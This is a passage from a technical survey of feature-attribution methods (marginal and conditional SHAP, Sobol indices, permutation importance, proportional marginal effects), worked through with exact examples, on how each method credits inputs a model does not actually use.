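G(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²).

At each of the four points G equals x₁, so Y = X₁ and X₂ is exogenous. But at the impossible combinations (1, 1) and (1, −1), G is −3. To explain the prediction at (1, 0), marginal SHAP uses four averages:

- with neither input known, 0;
- with x₁ = 1 known, −1, since X₂ is 0 half the time (output 1) and ±1 half the time (output −3);
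- with x₂ = 0 known, 0, because positive and negative values of X₁ cancel out;
- with both known, 1.

X₁ adds −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. X₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1, which is the whole prediction. At (−1, 0) the same calculation applies with the signs reversed, and at the other two points both inputs receive 0. The average absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂. An analyst who discarded the feature with the lower average would remove the only one the model needs.

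Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose calculating the averages over the extended support, which contains every combination of the values each feature can take on its own. They prove that a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature there. The proof writes the SHAP value as an average over groups that contain the feature minus an average over groups that don't. The second average doesn't depend on the feature's value, so if the SHAP value is always zero, the first doesn't either. Because the first average is an invertible transformation of the model, the model doesn't depend on the feature. In the four-point example, X₁ has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), so this test would keep it.

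The analyst can make this change by shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this also works for KernelSHAP, regardless of how well it approximates the true SHAP values.

Their guarantee for small averages is weaker. Suppose a model with d features returns values between 0 and 1, and one feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use that feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. But a constant function can always achieve an error of 0.25 or less, so with ten features the guarantee is only informative if ε is below 0.0025. The guarantee also only covers error on shuffled data, and the error on real data could be larger.

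The test is also one-sided. In the four-point example, it would keep X₂, which is exogenous, because G depends on x₂ at combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to eliminate features, and that they aimed to make an already popular practice sound.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about single predictions. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

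- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature receives what it would receive if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these two properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense when inputs are dependent. For Y = X₁, it gives X₂ an attribution of rx₂/2, but linearity requires zero. The theorems therefore don't apply to conditional SHAP, but the height and age example shows that it has a similar problem.

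Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a feature can have any attribution at a data point, however the model's output behaves as the feature moves within a small interval around its current value. For each combination of attribution and behavior, there is a model that has both and is simple enough for an ordinary neural network to represent.

With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the prediction minus the average output. We can keep the model fixed near the data point and raise or lower its output further away to give the average any value we want. So a model that is flat near the data point can have a large attribution there, and a model that is steep there can have an attribution of zero.

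Therefore, no test based on the attribution can reliably determine whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. Here, a test's sensitivity is its worst-case probability of detecting a response of a given size, and its specificity is its worst-case probability of correctly reporting no response. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the two can't add up to more than 1, the same total as for a coin flip.

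The paper also reports experiments, because a worst-case theorem leaves open whether the bad cases occur in practice. The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, each test varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output varied by more than a set threshold, chosen so that about a fifth of the tests would exceed it. In almost all cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether the change in output would exceed the threshold. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

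These experiments test whether a feature has a relatively large effect near one data point. An influential feature can have no effect there, as with X₂ in the last row of the Létoffé table, so a method could fail this test and still help find exogenous inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ detect a response of size ε with probability

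1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the response 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features one varies together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 runs. When the inputs are dependent, some of these trials may also use combinations that never occur.

### Adding the total Sobol index

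The smallest fix for Shapley effects is to report the total Sobol index beside them. The total indices of height and age are (0.36, 0) in the height model and (1, 0.64) in the height-for-age model, so age's index is zero only in the model that doesn't use age. In the cut-off example, the total indices of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.152, 0 and 0.2, and the input with the zero index, X₂, is again the unused one.

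We still need the Shapley effects, because the total index is a poor measure of importance when inputs are dependent. It ranks X₃ above X₁ in that example, although the coefficient of X₁ is twice as large.

According to Iooss and Prieur, an input with a total index of zero and a positive closed index is exogenous but must be correlated with the other inputs. For Y = X₁, they conclude that X₂ is "only important because of its correlation with X₁". This interpretation is valid as long as no input can be calculated from the others.

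The closed index alone would miss some exogenous inputs. For example, in the program that returns the weight of some flour, the bowl's weight receives credit only because it helps to interpret the scale reading. A total index of zero with a positive Shapley effect covers both this case and ordinary proxies.

Estimating the total index may require no extra computation. One of the two standard algorithms for estimating Shapley effects goes through every order of the inputs, and Iooss and Prieur point out that it also produces the closed and total indices. The other algorithm samples orders at random, which makes it suitable for models with many inputs. However, with the recommended settings it runs too few simulations per order to give accurate Sobol indices, so the analyst has to estimate the total indices separately.

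## Does ignoring the dependence between inputs solve the problem?

Ignoring the dependence solves part of the problem. Several popular methods change one input and leave the others fixed, even when the inputs normally vary together. These methods give an attribution of exactly zero to any input that is absent from the model's code. But an exogenous input can appear in the code, and these methods may then give it a nonzero attribution because of how the model behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur.

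### Methods that break the dependence

For a prediction at x, marginal SHAP averages over the absent inputs without regard to the present ones:

v(A) = E[G(x_A, X_notA)].

If the code doesn't contain X₂, fixing X₂ changes nothing inside the average, so X₂ is a null player and receives zero.

Baseline methods give absent inputs the values of a single reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the Shapley version Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Averaging it over reference cases drawn from the data gives marginal SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on diabetes patients, and only three of the ten features got non-zero coefficients. Baseline Shapley gave zero credit to the other seven, while conditional Shapley values gave them some.

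Integrated Gradients also needs a reference case, x′. Its credit for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the change in the input times the model's average slope in that input along the straight line from x′ to x. If the code doesn't contain the input, the slope is zero everywhere. The plain gradient is zero for the same reason.

Permutation importance is a global measure of how much a model's average error rises when the analyst shuffles one column of the data and runs the model again. Shuffling a column that the code never reads leaves every prediction unchanged. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that the total squared error increases on average by 2β̂ⱼ² Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)², where β̂ⱼ is the fitted coefficient and the sum runs over the records. A coefficient of zero therefore gives an importance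 of zero, as the exclusion property requires.

### Credit from impossible inputs

Shuffling a column can produce records that make no sense. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The model still returns a number for such a record, and that number goes into the attribution.

The effect is easy to see in an example from Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*. Let X₁ be standard normal, and let X₂ be 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider two programs, one returning x₁·x₂ and the other max(x₁, 0). They agree on every input that can occur. The output is a function of X₁ alone, so X₂ is exogenous to both. (X₂ is also a function of X₁, but this doesn't make the answer ambiguous, because we can't recover X₁ from X₂.)

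We can calculate the marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) for the program x₁·x₂ from four averages:

- with neither input known, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399;
- with x₁ = 1 known, 0.5, because X₂ is 1 half the time;
- with x₂ = 1 known, 0, because X₁ averages zero;
- with both known, 1.

X₂ adds −0.399 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its credit is the average of the two, about 0.05. For max(x₁, 0), X₂ adds nothing in either order and gets 0. The whole difference comes from the two averages that fix only one input, which include the impossible cases of a positive X₁ with X₂ = 0 and a negative X₁ with X₂ = 1.

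At (−2, 0), the program x₁·x₂ returns 0, as it does for every negative X₁. Marginal SHAP still gives X₂ a credit of 0.30 there, and the credit grows as X₁ becomes more negative.

Someone who fits a model to data doesn't choose between such codings deliberately. Rozenfeld considers a decision tree that splits on X₂ first and only then on X₁, which in the limit of many splits amounts to x₂·max(x₁, 0). Marginal SHAP then gives X₂ a credit of 0.25 at (1, 1). An equally accurate tree with no split on X₂ would give it zero. The other methods disagree across codings as well:

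| Credit for X₂ | x₁·x₂ | x₂·max(x₁, 0) | max(x₁, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Baseline Shapley at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 0 |

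Conditional SHAP is the same for all three programs because it only uses combinations of inputs that occur, but it gives X₂ credit as a proxy even when X₂ doesn't appear in the code. Only the total Sobol index is both the same for all three programs and zero for X₂.

### Limited support without a deterministic link

The problem can arise even when no input determines another. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) considers an input that equals a continuous function of another plus bounded noise. For example, let X₁ be standard normal and X₂ = X₁ + Z, where Z is independent of X₁ and uniform between −1 and 1. Neither input determines the other, but they never differ by more than 1.

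Suppose a program returns x₁, but adds 100 whenever x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −2 and −1. The inputs never take these values together, so the rule never applies, Y = X₁, and X₂ is exogenous. But marginal SHAP combines a record's x₁ with values of X₂ from other records, and about 15.4% of those values fall between −2 and −1. At (1.5, 1.5), the average output with only x₁ fixed is therefore 1.5 + 15.4 = 16.9. X₁ receives (16.9 + 1.5)/2 = 9.2 and X₂ receives (1.5 − 16.9)/2 = −7.7, although the prediction being explained is only 1.5.

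We could replace the 100 with any other number and make these credits as large as we like without changing any prediction on real data, so testing the model there could not reveal the rule.

### When similar models get different explanations

Miroshnikov and colleagues turned this observation into a stability theorem. They measured the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the data, and calculated the distance between the models' conditional SHAP explanations in the same way, over all inputs together. The distance between the explanations is never larger than the distance between the models, so two models that agree on the data have the same conditional explanations.

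Marginal SHAP has no such guarantee. Mixing records can create combinations of inputs that have zero probability in the data. Two models can then be identical on the data but differ on the mixed records, so their marginal explanations may differ too, as in the example with the added rule. Even when every combination is possible, the difference between two models' explanations can be arbitrarily large relative to the difference between the models. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this for cases where mixing makes some combinations vastly more common than they are in the data.

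They illustrate it with two inputs that are noisy copies of the same quantity. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each equal a standard normal variable plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, and X₃ is independent of both. The models

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃

differ only by x₂ − x₁, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. Marginal SHAP gives X₂ a credit of x₂ in the model that contains it and 0 in the other. Conditional SHAP gives it approximately x₂ in both.

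This instability is easier to defend than the one caused by the added rule. Every combination of the three inputs can occur, so X₂ is influential in one model and exogenous to the other, and marginal SHAP values correctly reflect the difference. But the instability is still a nuisance for anyone who wants consistent explanations. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, mention the US rules that require lenders to explain a refusal. A bank that retrained its model might switch from one of these formulas to the other and give the same applicant a different reason for almost the same score.

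### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about the two value functions since 2019. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) made the main case for marginal averages in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers someone enters into a program. The real features may affect one another, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. Setting one of those numbers by hand doesn't change the others. The average output after this intervention is exactly the marginal average, and we can calculate it without a causal model of the outside world.

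KernelSHAP uses marginal averages as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal averages are themselves the right quantity, and they wanted to discourage others from "improving" them. They also compared the two methods on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean. The marginal values came closer, but the comparison was almost certain to favour them because that formula is the marginal SHAP value in a linear model.

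Sundararajan and Najmi made a similar argument from the axioms. They want a model-level counterpart to the null-player axiom, called Dummy, which gives an input zero credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Conditional SHAP violates Dummy. They also point out that conditional averages taken directly from the data can be useless. If every value in a patient's record is unique to that patient, any one of them identifies the patient, so all features get equal credit regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this.

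Being a dummy is a narrower condition than being exogenous, because it must hold for every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. In the program x₁·x₂, X₂ is exogenous but not a dummy, so a method can satisfy the Dummy axiom and still give X₂ credit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular program works, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" and suits someone who uses the program to learn about the world. They supported this with three experiments.

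One paper used US health survey data on 25,535 people. Its linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some. The paper suggests that such credit could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but concedes that a simple correlation analysis could do this too.

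For the bank's side of the argument, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP values. As they more or less acknowledge, this is almost true by construction, because in a model whose log odds are linear, setting a feature to its average subtracts exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value from the log odds.

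The biological experiment is more informative because the correct answer doesn't come from either method. Chen and colleagues took gene expression data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP. A gene that the Lasso dropped is exogenous to the fitted model, so its marginal SHAP value of zero is correct, but the gene may still be one of the 40. Marginal SHAP also did better when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours.

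Kumar and colleagues reject both options and call the choice a "catch-22". Exact conditional values require the analyst to know up to 2^d distributions for d inputs. Marginal values depend on the model's predictions for records unlike those it was trained on. For example, if an engineer adds the product X₃ = X₁X₂ as a feature, nearly every mixed record violates that equation. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the mixed records KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

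Marginal SHAP has become the default in practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common open-source packages use it, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP do too. *shapr* (2025), written by the developers of a package for conditional values, still maintains that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent. Marginal SHAP may be popular partly because it is easy to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every absent input independently, which produces even more impossible records than marginal SHAP does.

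Neither slogan quite fits, because whether an input is exogenous depends only on the model's behaviour on the support of the data. Correlations in the data therefore shouldn't give an input credit, and predictions for impossible records shouldn't count.

### Attempts at a middle way

When one input is a function of another, *RelShap* (2026) fills in whatever the known inputs determine. If X₁ is known, it calculates X₂ from it, but if only X₂ is known, it averages over X₁ as marginal SHAP does, which can still produce impossible records. In the program x₁·x₂, knowing x₁ = 1 now gives the correct output of 1, but knowing x₂ = 1 still gives an average of 0. The credit for X₂ changes from 0.05 under marginal SHAP to −0.20, while in max(x₁, 0) it remains 0, so the credit still depends on how the function is coded.

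Rozenfeld avoids impossible records by calculating marginal SHAP separately for each value or range of one feature. In his example, we would explain the prediction at (1, 1) using only records in which X₁ is positive. Their average output is 0.798, so X₁ receives 1 − 0.798 = 0.202. The overall average is 0.399, which leaves 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399 to allocate, and for that we need to know which input causes the other. If X₁ causes X₂, Rozenfeld gives the remainder to X₁, and X₂ gets zero. If X₂ causes X₁, X₂ gets 0.399. The result is the same for every coding, but whether X₂ gets zero depends on the assumed causal direction, even though X₂ is exogenous in both cases.

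The method was tested on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. Drivers have a bonus-malus score that reflects their claims history. New drivers start at 100 and take years to get down to 50, so the standard method has to combine ages and scores that rarely occur together. Calculating the attribution values separately for each age showed that the effect of the score depended strongly on the driver's age. The standard values showed this much less clearly.

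Other proposals need causal knowledge from the start. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits each feature with its total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. An input the model doesn't use therefore receives credit if it causes one the model does use. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) argues that conditional values, which it calls "on-manifold", can conflict with the direction of cause and effect. It proposes intervening on the arrows of a causal graph.

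Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest grouping dependent inputs and treating each group as one player. If the groups are independent of each other, a group's marginal and conditional values are the same, and the stability problem disappears. The method also takes less computation because there are fewer players. But an exogenous input ends up in the same group as the influential input it is correlated with, so the method can't separate the two.

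Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling instead. They rescale each input to a normal distribution, predict the input of interest from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and then convert the results back to the original scale. If the rescaled inputs are jointly normal, the new records have the same distribution as the real ones. They also propose moving an input only to the two ends of a short interval around its observed value, which keeps the new records close to the data.

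They also prove that if the model predicts perfectly and the error is squared, the restricted permutation importance equals twice the total Sobol index before division by the output variance. Under the same assumptions, ordinary permutation importance equals twice a different index, which is zero only if the fitted model doesn't depend on the input.

An ideal restricted shuffle would give X₂ zero in all three programs in the table, because X₁ determines X₂, leaving nothing to shuffle. It would also give zero to the unused input in Y = X₁ at any correlation below 1. Of these proposals, only this one answers the question about exogeneity directly. It is difficult to apply in practice because the analyst has to know how each input varies given the others, and the assumption of joint normality fails for inputs such as X₂, which takes only two values.

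### What a zero certifies

An input is exogenous if its unrestricted permutation importance is exactly zero, provided that the analyst compares the outputs after permutation with the model's own original outputs. A zero then means that the output stays the same when we combine any real record of the other inputs with any value of this one (ignoring cases of probability zero), so we can calculate the output from the other inputs alone.

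The comparison with the model's own outputs matters because errors measured against real outcomes can cancel. Suppose the true outcome is X₁, the model returns x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the two inputs are independent and standard normal. The mean squared error is 0.25 both before and after we shuffle X₂, so the importance of X₂ is zero even though the model uses it.

A zero attribution for a single prediction still doesn't show that the model ignores the input, because contributions can cancel. For example, X₂ gets zero in the program x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) when Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients uses (−1, 0) as the reference case. For marginal SHAP, the four-point example showed that zeros on the real records alone are not enough, and the test of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also requires zeros on all the mixed records. An input that passes this test is either absent from this coding of the model or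 makes no practical difference to its output.

An input that is absent from the coding is exogenous, because the mixed records include all the real ones, but an exogenous input can still appear in the coding. An analyst who sees the credit of 0.05 for X₂ in x₁·x₂ can't tell from the number whether it comes from real records or impossible ones.

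## How do proportional marginal effects give exogenous inputs zero?

Total Sobol indices identify exogenous inputs, but they don't add up to 1 and can be small for an important input that has a close proxy. Shapley effects add up to 1 but give the proxy a share even when it is exogenous. Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects (PME) to avoid these problems, using an idea from linear regression. PME divide the whole output variance among the inputs and give exogenous inputs none of it.

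### The exclusion property in regression

The exclusion property requires a share of zero for every regressor with a coefficient of zero, and LMG violates it. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) also lists an inclusion property, which LMG satisfies. It requires a non-zero share for every regressor with a non-zero coefficient.

With two regressors, LMG splits b, the variance that either could explain, equally between them. In 2005 the economist Barry Feldman proposed proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which divides b in the ratio of a to c, the variances that only X₁ and only X₂ can explain:

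- X₁ receives a + b × a/(a + c),
- X₂ receives c + b × c/(a + c).

If the coefficient of X₂ is zero, then c = 0 and its share is zero. A small coefficient leads to a small share. For Y = X₁ + 0.1X₂ with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.8, LMG gives X₂ 35% of the variance and PMVD gives it 1%.

With more regressors, PMVD averages over orders as LMG does, but with unequal weights. At each step of an order, we calculate how much the regressors still to come would add to R². An order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of these amounts, so orders that leave the dispensable regressors until last get the largest weights. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* describes PMVD as a version of LMG with data-dependent weights.

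Coleman reports that PMVD software is patented in the United States, so the R package relaimpo offers it only to users elsewhere. R Documentation's *Proportional Marginal Variance Decomposition indices for linear and logistic models* describes another R function that also covers logistic regression.

### Why the weights must depend on the game

LMG and the Shapley value use the same weights in every game, but no fixed set of weights can satisfy the exclusion property. Two models are enough to prove this. When Y = X₁, the unused X₂ receives r² times the probability that it arrives before X₁, and when Y = X₂, the unused X₁ receives r² times the probability of the reverse order. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be zero.

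PME use an allocation called the proportional value, which calculates the weights from the game. The weight of an order is proportional to

1 / [v(first player) × v(first two players) × … × v(all players)].

Orders in which the group's value stays low for longer get more weight, so weak players tend to arrive early. As with any average over orders of arrival, the shares add up to v(D), and they can't be negative if adding a player never lowers a group's value.

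We can calculate the same shares without listing all d! orders. Let R(∅) = 1, and for every larger group A let

R(A) = v(A) / Σ [1 / R(A without i)],

where the sum runs over the players i in A. Player i receives R(D) / R(D without i). For two players, R({1}) = v({1}) and R({2}) = v({2}), and player 1's share simplifies to

v(D) × v({1}) / (v({1}) + v({2})).

Suppose two players are worth 1 and 3 alone and 8 together. The Shapley value splits the surplus of 4 equally, so they receive 3 and 5. The proportional value gives them 2 and 6, twice what each is worth alone.

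The same comparison applies to any two players in any group that contains them both. Under the proportional value, each player's presence multiplies the other's share by the same factor (equal proportional gains), whereas under the Shapley value it adds the same amount to the other's share (balanced contributions). Together with efficiency, each property uniquely determines the corresponding value.

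### Total indices instead of closed ones

The Shapley value gives the same result for closed and total Sobol indices, but the proportional value doesn't. We can see the difference in the height model and the height-for-age model, where X₁ is height, X₂ is age and their correlation is 0.8. Each cell gives the share of height, then the share of age:

| Model | Shapley effects | Proportional value, closed indices | Proportional value, total indices (PME) |
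|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.39 | 1, 0 |
| Y = X₁ − 0.8X₂ | 0.68, 0.32 | 1, 0 | 0.61, 0.39 |

With closed indices, the proportional value would be worse than the Shapley value for our purpose. It would give age 39% in the model that ignores age and nothing in the model that uses it, because a closed index of zero means only that an input is uninformative by itself. Herin and colleagues therefore defined PME as the proportional values of the total indices.

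For two inputs with total indices T₁ and T₂, PME divide the variance in proportion to these indices, so X₁ receives T₁/(T₁ + T₂). If the model is linear and both inputs are standard normal, T₁ and T₂ both contain the factor 1 − r², which cancels, so the shares are proportional to the squared coefficients at any correlation. In the height-for-age model, the shares are therefore 1/1.64 and 0.64/1.64.

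We can also write the two-input PME in terms of the Shapley effect Sh₁:

PME₁ − 1/2 = (Sh₁ − 1/2) / (T₁ + T₂).

When the inputs largely duplicate each other's information, T₁ + T₂ is less than 1 and the gap between the inputs' PME is wider than the gap between their Shapley effects. The gap is narrower when the sum is greater than 1, which happens when the inputs explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, because they interact or because one is a suppressor. The sum is 0.36 in the height model and 1.64 in the height-for-age model, so the two models have different PME even though their Shapley effects are the same.

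### What happens when a total index is zero

The weights contain 1/v, so they are undefined if a group has a value of zero. An exogenous input has a total index of zero, so the original proportional value can't be calculated when the model has one. Herin and colleagues replace every zero with the same small positive number ε, calculate the shares, and let ε shrink to zero. In the height model, age receives ε/(0.36 + ε), which tends to 0.

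They then prove the main theorem. If one exogenous group of inputs, E, is larger than every other exogenous group, then every input in E has a PME of zero and every input outside E has a positive PME.

If E contains k inputs, each group of inputs from E has a total index of zero, while every other group of k or more inputs has a positive one. An order that begins with the k inputs in E therefore passes through k groups of value ε, and its weight grows like 1/εᵏ. Every other order passes through fewer such groups, so its weight grows more slowly. As ε shrinks to zero, all the weight goes to the orders that begin with E. In these orders, the inputs in E contribute nothing, because the value is still zero after the last of them is added. The variance is then divided among the remaining inputs using only positive values, so each gets a positive share.

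An input adds as much when it arrives first in the total-index game as when it arrives last in the closed-index game. PME therefore credit exogenous inputs only for what they add once we know all the inputs the model uses. In Y = X₁, this sets the probability of the order "X₂, then X₁" to zero, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which input matters.

Cho and Joseph show that if E contains every other exogenous group, the remaining inputs get the same shares as they would if we deleted E and recomputed the shares. Adding a proxy to the list of inputs therefore doesn't change any other input's share, unless the proxy is so good that it could replace an input the model uses. Under the Shapley effects, by contrast, each additional near-copy reduced the share of the input it copied.

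### Examples with exact answers

In the model Y = X₁ + X₂ with an unused input X₃ that has correlation r with X₁, the proportional marginal effects (PME) of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 whenever |r| < 1. At r = 0.9, their Shapley effects are 0.298, 0.5 and 0.203.

Cho and Joseph changed this model slightly, to

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃,

with the same correlation of 0.9. X₃ is now influential, though hardly so. Its Shapley effect is 0.2028 and its PME is 0.0000005. The near-zero share matters in practice, because few analysts would care about the difference between a coefficient of 0.001 and one of zero.

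Herin and colleagues also let the coefficients of two correlated inputs differ. In Y = X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, X₂ and X₃ have correlation r, and X₁ is independent of both. If β = 10 and r is close to 1, their formulas give X₂ and X₃ Shapley effects of 49.6% each, but PME of 98.2% for X₂ and 1.0% for X₃.

For the Ishigami function with an unused fourth input, they estimated PME in the same simulations as the Shapley effects. The PME of X₄ was zero throughout and the other three didn't vary with the correlation. We can calculate the exact shares:

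| Input | Shapley effect, r = 0 | Shapley effect, r close to 1 or −1 | PME, any r |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 15.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| X₂ | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| X₃ | 4.2% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| X₄ (unused) | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |

PME can be smaller than the Shapley effect for a stronger input and larger for a weaker one, as happens with X₁ and X₃ respectively at r = 0. The total indices of X₁ and X₃ are 19.4% and 8.3%, and both include the 8.3% that comes from their interaction. The Shapley value removes the double count by subtracting half of it from each index. The proportional value reduces both indices by the same percentage, so it subtracts more from X₁.

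### Estimates from a sample

In the Ishigami simulations, Herin and colleagues could hold three inputs fixed and draw new values of X₄. The output didn't change, so the estimated total index of X₄ was exactly zero. An analyst who only has a table of past inputs and outputs can't do this. One alternative is to find records in which the other inputs are similar and measure how much the output varies among them.

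Herin and colleagues tried this with a model of a robot arm. The arm has a fixed shoulder and four segments, and the output is the distance from the shoulder to the tip. The first length, L₁, is uniform between 0 and 1, and each later length is uniform between 0 and the length before it. The four angles are uniform over a full circle and strongly correlated. From a single sample of 2,000 arms, using six nearest neighbours, they obtained:

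| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 35.4% | 48.0% |
| L₂ | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| L₃ | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| L₄ | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| A₁ | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| A₂ | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| A₃ | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| A₄ | 7.2% | 5.5% |

They found it reassuring that no input had a PME of zero, since the calculation involves all eight. But A₁ is exogenous. In their formula, each segment's direction is the sum of its own angle and all the earlier ones, so changing A₁ rotates the whole arm about the shoulder without changing the distance to the tip. A₁ appears in every term but cancels out, so its exact PME is zero. Their estimate of 4.9% is larger than those for L₃ and L₄, which do affect the distance.

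The theorem is still correct, because it concerns exact values. But neighbouring arms have similar, not identical, lengths and angles, so some of the variation these cause ends up in the estimated total index of A₁. The example is therefore a good test of the estimator, which fails it.

Foucault and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for the CT radiation program NCICT, with eight inputs and 8,848 scan records. For the brain dose from head scans, the Shapley effects and PME agreed closely on the leading inputs, with 27.6% and 27.0% for the tube current-time product and 23.9% and 23.7% for the tube voltage. They differed more on the scan's start and end points, which have a correlation of 0.79. The end point's share fell from 21.2% under the Shapley effects to 15.4% under PME, and the start point's share rose from 9.6% to 11.2%.

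They too concluded from the positive PME that none of the inputs was exogenous. This is weak evidence, because an estimated PME will nearly always be positive. The estimated total index is an average of sample variances, which are positive unless the outputs happen to be identical. Some estimates were also off by several percentage points. For scans of multiple areas, the patient's gender had an estimated Shapley effect of −4.8% on the brain dose, although the exact effect can't be negative. Given errors of that size, gender's PME of 3.6% is too small to show that it matters to that dose.

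PME need no more runs of the model than Shapley effects, because both can use the same estimated total indices. But PME require an index for every non-empty group of inputs: 255 groups for eight inputs and over a million for twenty.

### Do PME add anything to the total indices?

Exact total indices are enough to find exogenous inputs, because every input in an exogenous group has an individual total index of zero. PME are useful afterwards, for dividing the variance among the other inputs.

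Rescaling the total indices to add up to 1 can divide the variance badly among the inputs. In Y = X₁ + X₂, with an unused X₃ whose correlation with X₁ is r = 0.9, the total indices are 0.095, 0.5 and 0. Rescaling them gives X₁ only 16% of the variance and X₂ 84%, although the two have equal coefficients and are independent of each other. The total index of X₁ is low because X₃ could nearly replace it. PME also use the total indices of groups of inputs, and they give X₃ zero and X₁ and X₂ half of the variance each.

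A simpler alternative is to delete the inputs that the total indices identify as exogenous and then calculate the Shapley effects of the rest. This also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Cho and Joseph object that a weak input may escape deletion and then receive a large Shapley effect. With the coefficient of 0.001, an exact test would keep X₃, which would then receive 20% of the variance. An analyst could set a threshold to exclude it, but its share would jump from 0 to 20% as soon as it crossed the threshold. In this example, X₃'s PME rises gradually from zero as the coefficient does, which seems the best reason to prefer PME to the two-step method.

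### What the proportional rule gives up

PME can change abruptly when the model's output barely changes. In the previous section's models, X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and 2X₁ + X₃, the inputs X₁ and X₂ are noisy copies of the same quantity. If X₃ is standard normal, the PME of X₂ is 40% in the first model and 0 in the second, while its Shapley effect only falls from 40% to 39%.

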